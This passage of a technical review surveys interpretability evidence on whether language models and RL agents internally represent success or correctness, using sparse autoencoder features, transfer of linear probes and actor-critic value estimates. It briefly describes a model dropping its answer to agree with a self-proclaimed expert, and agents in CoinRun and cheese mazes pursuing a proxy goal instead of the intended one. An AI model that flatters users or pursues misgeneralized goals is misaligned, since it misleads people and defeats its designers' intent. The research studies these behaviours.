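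### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A network can store a quantity just as well in a direction that runs through many neurons as in a single neuron. A hidden state can also hold more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are present at a time and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover these directions.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic used on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder is a separate small network with two layers. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations f_i, none of them negative. Its decoder has one direction d_i for each feature and rebuilds the hidden state as

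x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the hidden state. The other term charges for every active feature, and λ sets the price. (The length of d_i appears in it because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the charge by making the activations tiny and the directions enormous.)

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a sparsity penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. The lower penalty favors the single feature. If many hidden states lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to give that direction its own entry, even without labels for what it means.

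Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### The code error feature

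One feature in the smallest dictionary responded to mistakes in code. Templeton and colleagues first saw it on a Python function that adds "left" and the misspelled variable "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in C and in Scheme, which looks quite different, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence giving directions. Other inputs that activated it included division by zero, adding a string to a number and writing to an invalid memory address.

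The researchers also fixed the feature's value while the model ran. At three times the feature's highest normal activation, the model predicted an error message for a correct function. At a large negative value, it predicted the correct function's output when given the version with the misspelling. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function without the mistake. So the feature affects what the model predicts, at least at these extreme settings.

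Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that these names can mislead, because most activations of the paper's best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, have nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations of the code error feature may also be unrelated to code errors.

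### Failure or the look of faulty text

A feature could respond to many kinds of bug because they share some visible sign, without representing failure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar problem in features that seem to represent reasoning. They picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them or paraphrased real reasoning so that they no longer activated, and no feature passed every test.

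Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty on active features. Suppose all failures share a cue of size 3 along one direction, while whatever else makes each one a failure is spread over 100 other directions, with a size of 0.3 along each. The two parts are equally large overall. With λ = 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1, the loss is lowest when every activation is reduced by 0.5 and any that would become negative are set to zero. The cue then has an activation of 2.5, and the rest is lost. An autoencoder is therefore more likely to find a feature for a common sign of failure, such as an error message, than one for failure in general, which takes many forms.

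The code error feature passes some of these tests. It detects more than odd spelling, since it does not respond to the misspelling in English but does respond to an expression such as 1 / 0, which contains no misspelling. But most of the reported examples are mistakes that would stop a program or trigger a warning, so the feature may represent something like "an error message is coming", which would also explain the effect of turning it up. Better tests of whether it represents failure would be a program that runs without errors but returns the wrong answer, and a function that works but looks faulty because it consistently uses the name "rihgt".

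Wrong programs often look correct. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should check the even positions in a list but checks the odd ones. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that would detect such errors by comparing hidden states for right and wrong programs written for the same task. In four language models, the direction identified correct programs better than the probability the model gave to the code or its stated confidence. Because both programs attempt the same task, the direction can't work just by tracking how easy the task is, though right and wrong attempts may still differ in style.

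### Before the model writes any code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) gave short Python problems to Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. They searched all 26 layers for the features whose activation at the end of the prompt best predicted whether the model's program would pass its tests. Because the model had not yet written the program, these predictions could not depend on how the code looked.

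They report that the best feature for wrong programs had an F1 score of 0.821, while the best feature for right programs scored only 0.504. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are flagged correctly, with recall, the share of all programs of the target kind that the feature flags.) They conclude that the model represents incorrect code as an anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code.

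The scores do not support that conclusion. The model failed about 70% of the problems, so a detector that flagged every program as wrong would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The feature for wrong programs has a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, so it flags nearly everything. AUROC does not depend on how common failure is, and both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. Tahimic and Cheng also argue that the feature for right programs responds to tidy formatting rather than correctness, but they read it at a point where there is no program, and so no formatting for it to respond to.

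The full hidden state does much better than single features. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt for 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.881. The AUROC was 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length, while length alone gave 0.657.

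Such a probe may mostly rank tasks by how hard they are for the model. That is a legitimate estimate of value, since only difficulty distinguishes one task's prospects from another's before work begins. But it isn't evidence that the model can tell when an attempt has gone wrong.

### Correctness or uncertainty

As with the maze axis, a feature that seems to track wrong answers may only track uncertainty. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four-option MMLU questions. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when the probability is spread evenly. To find features for incorrectness, they compared confident right answers with confident wrong ones. To find features for uncertainty, they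 compared confident right answers with uncertain right ones.

Patel and colleagues found 700 features in Llama that were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases. They then suppressed features from each group. Suppressing uncertainty features lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Of the 137 incorrectness features tested, 68% made almost no difference when suppressed, and the average change in accuracy was −0.03%. They conclude that the model has features that reliably track its errors but have no effect when suppressed.

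Many of the 255 features may also not track errors at all. The researchers screened very many features without correcting for the number of tests, as they acknowledge, so some must have passed by luck. Only 7.5% stayed in the same group when the researchers used a looser definition of uncertainty, and most of the others moved into the mixed group. On new questions, the incorrectness features predicted errors at close to chance.

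The mixed features did predict errors. Three from a single layer gave an AUROC of 0.787 on new questions, and letting the model skip questions that they marked as risky raised its accuracy from 62% to 81%, with 53% of questions still answered. But the entropy of the model's own answer gave an AUROC of 0.805, so there is no sign that these features carry more information about correctness than the model's uncertainty does. Suppressing 55 mixed features cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, and the same features had similar effects on science questions and reading comprehension. The signal they share across tasks is therefore mostly uncertainty, which fits the evidence that the value axis tracks confidence.

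Weak effects from suppression are not unusual for features chosen by correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show mathematically that how a feature varies with behaviour does not, in general, determine what changing it will do. In tests on four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions from linear probes got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the hidden state. If suppressing an error feature has no effect, the model could therefore still represent failure elsewhere. A feature with a large effect could also have little to do with failure.

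### Features for finished tasks

There is much less evidence about features for completed tasks than for errors. This may be partly because errors leave recognizable text, such as an exception message, while success often has no distinctive text.

Robots offer a more direct test because the result of each action is visible. Two recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on 500 recorded attempts and looked for those associated with success and failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained its autoencoders without task or outcome information, and many of the features kept the same meaning in new attempts. For example, some became active when the gripper was about to close on a black bowl.

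Such a feature tracks one step of one task. A general completion signal would also have to respond when a drawer shuts or a cup reaches its shelf, but not when the gripper closes on the wrong bowl.

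## The case for a separate signal in each kind of task

Checking a sum, recalling who wrote a novel and choosing a sensible ending for a story are different tasks, so a language model could learn to tell good results from bad ones separately in each, without using a common measure. If the model had a single success signal, a probe trained on one set of questions should work about as well on another, but probes often do worse on the second set.

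### Seven sets of questions

Azizian and colleagues make the fullest case for separate signals. Three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, answered questions from seven datasets. Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA cover general knowledge, SQuAD tests comprehension of a passage, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K cover school mathematics. A judging model compared each answer with the reference answer. The researchers trained one probe per dataset on the hidden state at the end of the answer and tested every probe on every dataset.

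The probes for the three general-knowledge sets transferred to one another's questions, but the probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer outside their own subject. The cosine similarity between probes roughly followed this pattern. It was low for most pairs but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Its correlation with transfer was 0.59, so it accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

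The researchers also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These worked as well as the ordinary ones, but probes for different tasks mostly relied on different dimensions of the hidden state. The overlap was above 30% for the pairs that transferred well and below 15% for most others. (A penalty of this kind tends to keep one of several interchangeable dimensions more or less arbitrarily, so a small overlap can also arise between probes that read the same thing.)

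A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did much worse, even though the researchers used labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. A larger probe, with 16 small networks and a component that chose between them, did no better than a linear one. A probe trained on all seven datasets nearly matched the specialised probes, but so did adding the seven specialised probes' weights together. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping probes would have interfered with one another when added, so the probes' directions must be close to perpendicular.

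They suspect that transfer fails because the hidden states form a separate cluster for each kind of task, and the clusters are much further apart than the right and wrong answers within them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if a task shifts all its hidden states by the same amount, all its scores also shift by the same amount. That changes the threshold above which a score should count as "right", but not the task's AUROC.

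That matters to anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm. Azizian and colleagues wanted the probe to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on a task it had never seen. Ordinary probes approved 34% on average, but in a fifth of cases they approved 69% or more. A cautious method for setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the right answers instead of 52%.

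### Misconceptions, made-up answers and story endings

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using prepared right and wrong answers rather than answers the models wrote. The probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on new TruthfulQA questions across 11 models. In eight of those models, the paper also tested TruthfulQA probes on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The average AUROC there was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model.

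On HaluEval, in which each item has a question, a passage and an answer, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing. At 0.18, the probe ranks the wrong answer above the right one in 82% of pairs. Yet a probe refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99, and the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the TruthfulQA direction was only 0.08. Cho and colleagues conclude that each dataset has a readable correctness signal, but that the signals point in different directions.

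I doubt that the HaluEval probe detects correctness. GPT-2, the smallest model in the study with 124 million parameters, scored 0.98 on HaluEval when the probe was refitted there, but only 0.58 on science questions and 0.55 on common sense. A model that can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones in school science is unlikely to do it almost perfectly elsewhere. The wrong answers in HaluEval probably have a recognisable style. If so, the angle between the two probes is weak evidence of how the model represents success.

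*Correctness Is a Direction* tests transfer by using a direction to choose among the possible answers to a question. The direction is a difference of means computed from 50 ARC science questions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most natural continuation of a short description.

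| Questions | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction helps with history, which suggests a signal for factual correctness in general. It lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, and on TruthfulQA it gives little of the gain that a direction built from TruthfulQA can give. But the HellaSwag result is weaker evidence for a separate signal than it seems, because a direction built from HellaSwag itself raised accuracy there by about 6 points in Qwen but lowered it by 4.7 points in Gemma and 16.4 in Llama. The method therefore does badly on HellaSwag in Gemma and Llama whichever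 task the direction comes from, perhaps because the models' own probabilities are already a good guide to natural continuations.

The answer can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures transfer among three datasets by how far a probe beats always guessing the more common label. Probes moved to another dataset kept 81% of this advantage in Llama but none in Gemma or Qwen.

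### Transfer in one direction only

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared trivia questions with MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They probed Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after its answer, to predict whether it would endorse that answer when asked. (The label is therefore the model's own verdict and not the answer key.)

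A probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI, where MNLI's own probe scored 0.868. The cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.132. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe detected a general evaluative signal, while the TriviaQA probe relied on something particular to trivia.

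They also trained probes to predict whether the model's second attempt would be right, using only cases in which it had replaced a wrong answer. When tested on the other task, these probes scored barely above chance in one direction (0.547) and below chance in the other (0.477). This is expected, since whether a model can fix an error depends on what it has learned about the subject.

### Asking the model to judge

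The correctness direction for the same statements can change with the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52", and false ones. In one condition the model saw only the statement, and in others an instruction such as "Is the following correct?" came first.

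Without an instruction asking for a verdict, a probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities, but a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly. With the instruction, the two probes scored 1.0 and 0.96. For the city statements, the directions with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular. Asking for a verdict seems to make the signal more similar across tasks, which fits the idea that the shared signal is the model's opinion.

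The instruction did not help on every task. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, could detect whether they were correct (AUROC 0.82). A probe trained on a version with two names, which the model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-name statements. For three-step sums, even a probe trained on the sums themselves scored only 0.59 after the model was asked whether the statement was correct. In such cases the hidden state may contain no verdict for a probe from another task to detect.

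Transfer also depends on the layer. A probe trained on plain city statements scored close to 0 on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in the middle layers. Early layers apparently represent whether a sentence contains "not" more strongly than whether it is true. Probing only one layer can therefore show reversed transfer when a later layer would show successful transfer.

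### Twenty-five tasks

The broadest transfer test is more favourable to a shared signal. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations. The model first wrote out a step-by-step solution. They copied the hidden state at each token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether its answer was right. They trained probes to predict this outcome from the hidden state.

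They then tested each probe on the 24 other tasks. In both models, 587 of the 600 pairs beat chance. The average AUROC was modest, at 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for probes tested on their own task. Transfer was a little better between tasks that need similar reasoning (0.71 and 0.67) than between the rest (0.65 and 0.62). In Llama, arithmetic differed from the other tasks.

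Copying works better at some points in a solution than at others, so a probe could transfer by detecting a token's position in the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this by shuffling the labels among tokens at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels transferred at 0.52 and 0.51, so position explains very little of the transfer.

This is good evidence of a shared signal, but it is less clear that the signal represents success, because the label records whether a hidden state holds enough information to solve the problem. That can be true even when the model's own written solution ends in a wrong answer.

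### How both views can be true

Weak transfer on nearly every pair is what one would see if each task's signal had a shared part and a private part. Suppose that in task k the average success differs from the average failure by

d_k = a·u + b·w_k

where u is a direction common to all tasks and w_k belongs to task k alone. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that the private part is twice as long as the shared part, and let the hidden states vary randomly around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

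The length of d_k is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. The directions for two different tasks share only the u component, so their dot product is 1 × 1 = 1 and their cosine similarity is 1/5 = 0.2.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For a probe direction of length 1, let g be the gap between the average success score and the average failure score. Success and failure scores each have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between one success and one failure has a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(g/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

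- On its own task, a probe along d_k has a gap of 2.24, and the AUROC is Φ(1.58) = 0.94.
- On another task, only the shared part helps. The gap is 1/√5 = 0.45, and the AUROC is Φ(0.32) = 0.62.
- A probe along u has a gap of 1 on every task, and the AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

In this model, one direction works on every task. But a researcher who compared probes would find a cosine of 0.2 and a drop from 0.94 to 0.62, and might well conclude that each task has its own signal.

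One can also work backwards to the cosine, which in this example equals the ratio of the two values inside Φ, 0.32/1.58. The same calculation with the averages from the 25-task study gives a cosine of about 0.4 in both models, which would make the private part only slightly larger than the shared one. This estimate is rough because real hidden states don't vary equally in all directions.

The example also produces one-way transfer. If one task has a small private part (b = 0.5) and another a large one (b = 2), the probe from the first scores 0.74 on the second, while the probe from the second scores 0.62 on the first. Kumaran and colleagues found a much bigger difference. The AUROCs within their two tasks imply that the gap should be about twice as large in the better direction than in the other, but it was about seven times as large. The shape of the random variation must therefore also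 differ between trivia and MNLI.

### Why joint training helps

If a probe's training data come from several tasks, the shared part appears in all of them, while each private part appears in only one. Averaging over K tasks therefore leaves u unchanged and shrinks the private remainder to a length of 2/√K. The table shows the resulting AUROC in the example.

| Tasks in the training mix | AUROC on a new task | AUROC on a task in the mix |
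|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 0.76 | 0.76 |

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. A probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate, close to guessing, on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task not included in the training data. Adding more datasets helped much more than adding examples, and about ten examples per dataset were enough. This is because, as in the example, more data from one task gives a better estimate of that task's direction, including its private part, and only new tasks can average the private part away.

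Cho and colleagues trained on three question sets and tested on a fourth. The average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B, and all five instruction-tuned models ended between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05, but they were both the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could explain the result. On the same three kinds of question, asking Qwen2-7B whether the answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, so the shared signal may be the same judgment the model gives when asked.

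A joint probe must be tested on a task outside its training mix, because it can do well on every task in the mix even if the tasks have nothing in common. If a = 0 and b = 6 in the example, a probe trained on seven tasks adds up seven unrelated directions and scores about 0.95 on each of those tasks and 0.5 on any other.

This problem arises in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They mostly failed on two kinds of lie. In one, the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which Ying and colleagues take as confirmation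 that a general direction exists. The transfer among the five types supports a general direction for those types, but for the lies, the joint probe may just be adding separate signals together.

The same reasoning weakens the case that Azizian and colleagues make against a shared signal. In the example with a = 1 and b = 2, a joint probe trained on six tasks scores 0.71 on a seventh, far above chance but far below the 0.94 scored by a probe trained on the seventh task itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also scores 0.71. The separate probes' weights add up to exactly the joint probe, and their shared parts reinforce one another instead of interfering. A model with a shared direction would therefore produce all three of their observations. Ruling out a shared direction would require the joint probe to score about 0.5 on the task left out.

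### What near-perpendicular probes prove

In the example, the best probe points straight from the average failure to the average success. Real probes usually don't, because their weights also cancel out variation unrelated to the label, as the maze probe's did in the first section. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of about 0.3 in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen between a probe's weights and the direction separating the two groups. Probes trained for the same task on overlapping sets of questions could also differ, with a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the least similar pair. The difference between the group averages was far more stable, at 0.99. Two tasks could therefore have much the same difference between success and failure and still produce probes at a wide angle to each other.

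Ordinary cosine similarity also gives every dimension equal importance, including dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the hidden states have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, most of the variation in each probe's scores comes from the first dimension, and the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83.

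Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

This version predicted almost all the variation in transfer between their datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores, and probes that give similar scores will have similar AUROCs. It still shows that the ordinary cosine can be a poor guide to transfer.

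How a probe is trained also affects how well it transfers. Cho and colleagues fitted a TruthfulQA probe for Qwen2-7B in all 3,584 dimensions, and it scored 0.50 on science questions and 0.47 on common sense. When they fitted it in only the five dimensions most closely related to the label, it scored 0.64 and 0.61. Some of the failure to transfer therefore came from the probe, which had fitted details specific to TruthfulQA.

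*Correctness Is a Direction* avoids the problem with probe weights by comparing differences of means, so its low cosines are stronger evidence of separate signals. But they didn't predict transfer well either. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cosine between the ARC and MMLU biology directions was below 0.16, but the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by almost as much as on ARC. The biology direction, built from a few dozen examples at most, didn't improve accuracy on biology. The low cosine probably reflects a bad estimate of the biology direction more than a separate signal.

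Small cosines between probe directions show that one probe will not be the best for every task, which is reason enough to want labelled examples from the task at hand. The directions could still have a substantial part in common, because a cosine of 0.2 is far larger than two random directions would usually give in spaces of this size.

A better test is to remove the shared part and see what remains. Ying and colleagues extracted four general directions by training on several types of truth together, removed them from the hidden states, and trained new probes on each type separately. The new probes were still accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others. At least for statements of this kind, the model seems to have both a signal that works across types and separate signals that each work for only one.

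## Game and maze agents

An agent that learns a game from scratch has no human text to learn about success from, so if its network represents success, that representation must have come from training on reward. In agents with a critic, the critic estimates value, but it is less clear whether the part that chooses actions uses that estimate, or whether one estimate can work for many games.

### Actor and critic

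Most of the agents below learn by an actor-critic method, in which "actor" is another name for the policy. The agent plays for a while, and a training program then uses the record of its play to adjust both the actor and the critic. It moves the critic's estimate V(s_t) toward the return G_t, the discounted reward that actually followed, by reducing the squared error (G_t − V(s_t))². It changes the actor's weights in proportion to

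(G_t − V(s_t)) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the actor gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The difference G_t − V(s_t) is the action's advantage. If play went better than the critic expected, the action becomes more likely, and if it went worse, less likely.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the discount factor is 0.99. When the agent is twenty steps from the cheese, a good critic estimates a value of 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. The agent then takes a wrong turn and needs thirty steps instead, so its return is about 7.4. The advantage is about −0.8, so training makes the wrong turn less likely. Without the critic, training would reinforce the wrong turn, because the return is positive.

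Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most of these agents, estimates the advantage from a weighted sum of TD errors. It also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. If the limit is 20% and an action had a probability of 0.5, raising that probability above 0.6 does not improve the training objective any further.

The actor and critic can share one network, with a small output layer for each, or have separate networks. A shared hidden state has to contain the information the critic uses to estimate value, so the actor's output layer can use that information too. A separate actor network is not trained to predict value. In either design, the critic is needed only during training.

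### What each network learns

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and separate actor and critic networks in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. They measured the mutual information between an agent's hidden states and four other quantities, or how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about each quantity. The table shows how this mutual information changed in PPO agents when separate networks replaced a shared one.

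| Information in the hidden states | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action connects two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Its hidden state needs only two settings, "accept" and "reject", so it can play perfectly without representing value. The smallest hidden state that allows perfect value estimates has one setting for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left. That state would not be enough to play well, because knowing the value doesn't tell the agent whether to accept the next part.

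The 37% rise in the actor's information about value seems to contradict this. The researchers traced the rise to the critic, which, through the advantage, pushes the actor toward situations where the image contains more information about value. The share of that information extracted by the actor's network did not change significantly. A probe that reads value from an actor may therefore be detecting what is already plain on the screen, so it needs to be compared with a probe trained on the screen alone.

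Some algorithms also train the actor's network to predict value. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, this improved play only when the training batches were large and varied. They suggest that the useful value information is the part that holds across levels. If so, training on many levels could encourage an agent to develop a general signal.

### Looking for value in the actor

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for estimates of state value inside PPO agents that play Pong against each other, mostly in an agent with separate networks. One of their methods trains a probe without labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. The researchers recorded hidden states for the same moment from both players' sides and trained the probe to give them opposite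 scores. An extra term in the training objective kept the probe from outputting 0 every time.

In the late layers of the critic, this probe found a direction that behaved like value. In the actor, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both facts reverse when the players swap sides, so they also meet the probe's condition. Probes trained on the critic's outputs found value in the actor, but they may have been detecting the ball's position too, since it probably predicts much of the value in Pong. The critic's outputs were also poor labels, because its value estimate hardly changed until the ball had passed the paddle. Dumas and colleagues describe the work as an initial exploration and did not measure the accuracy of any of the probes.

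Even when the critic has a clear estimate of value, the actor may not follow it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin for a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

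The researchers then checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and removing the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. To test whether the actor had learned to seek the wall too, the researchers made it permeable. An actor that sought the states its critic valued most would have stopped there or come back. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

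Even an explicit value estimate is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will pursue in a new setting.

### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained PPO agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in detail the goals inside one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters that receives the maze as a small colour image. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

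When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places split at a fork, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: from the cheese to the top-right corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. A perfect player would ignore the straight-line distance, because walls make it irrelevant. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, so there is only weak evidence that the agent responds to cheese merely because it looks close.

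The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its hidden state has 128 channels, each a coarse 16 × 16 grid covering the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye whose high values followed the cheese. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

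But the channels contain more than the cheese's position. The replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place, measured over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing 11 random channels changed the probabilities by about 0.6% or less.

When Mini and colleagues raised one cell of channel 55 to +5.5, changing only one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all 11 channels. An agent that made the right move with a probability of 0.647 at each step would walk a ten-step path without error only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after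 a detour. Targets far from the route to the top right were the hardest to reach. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

### Two vectors

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with two difference vectors. One, the cheese vector, is the hidden state for a maze with cheese minus the hidden state for the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting square in both. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect.

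A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. This limit comes from the map-like channels, in which each cell corresponds to a region of the maze. In a simplified channel with a row of five cells, cheese in the middle produces (0, 0, 3, 0, 0), which is also the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector in another maze with cheese in the middle leaves only zeros. If the cheese is at the right-hand end, subtraction gives (0, 0, −3, 0, 3), and the 3 that marks the cheese remains. In the real network, a 16 × 16 channel covers a 25 × 25 maze, so each cell spans about one and a half tiles, and moving the cheese by more than two tiles puts its mark in a different cell.

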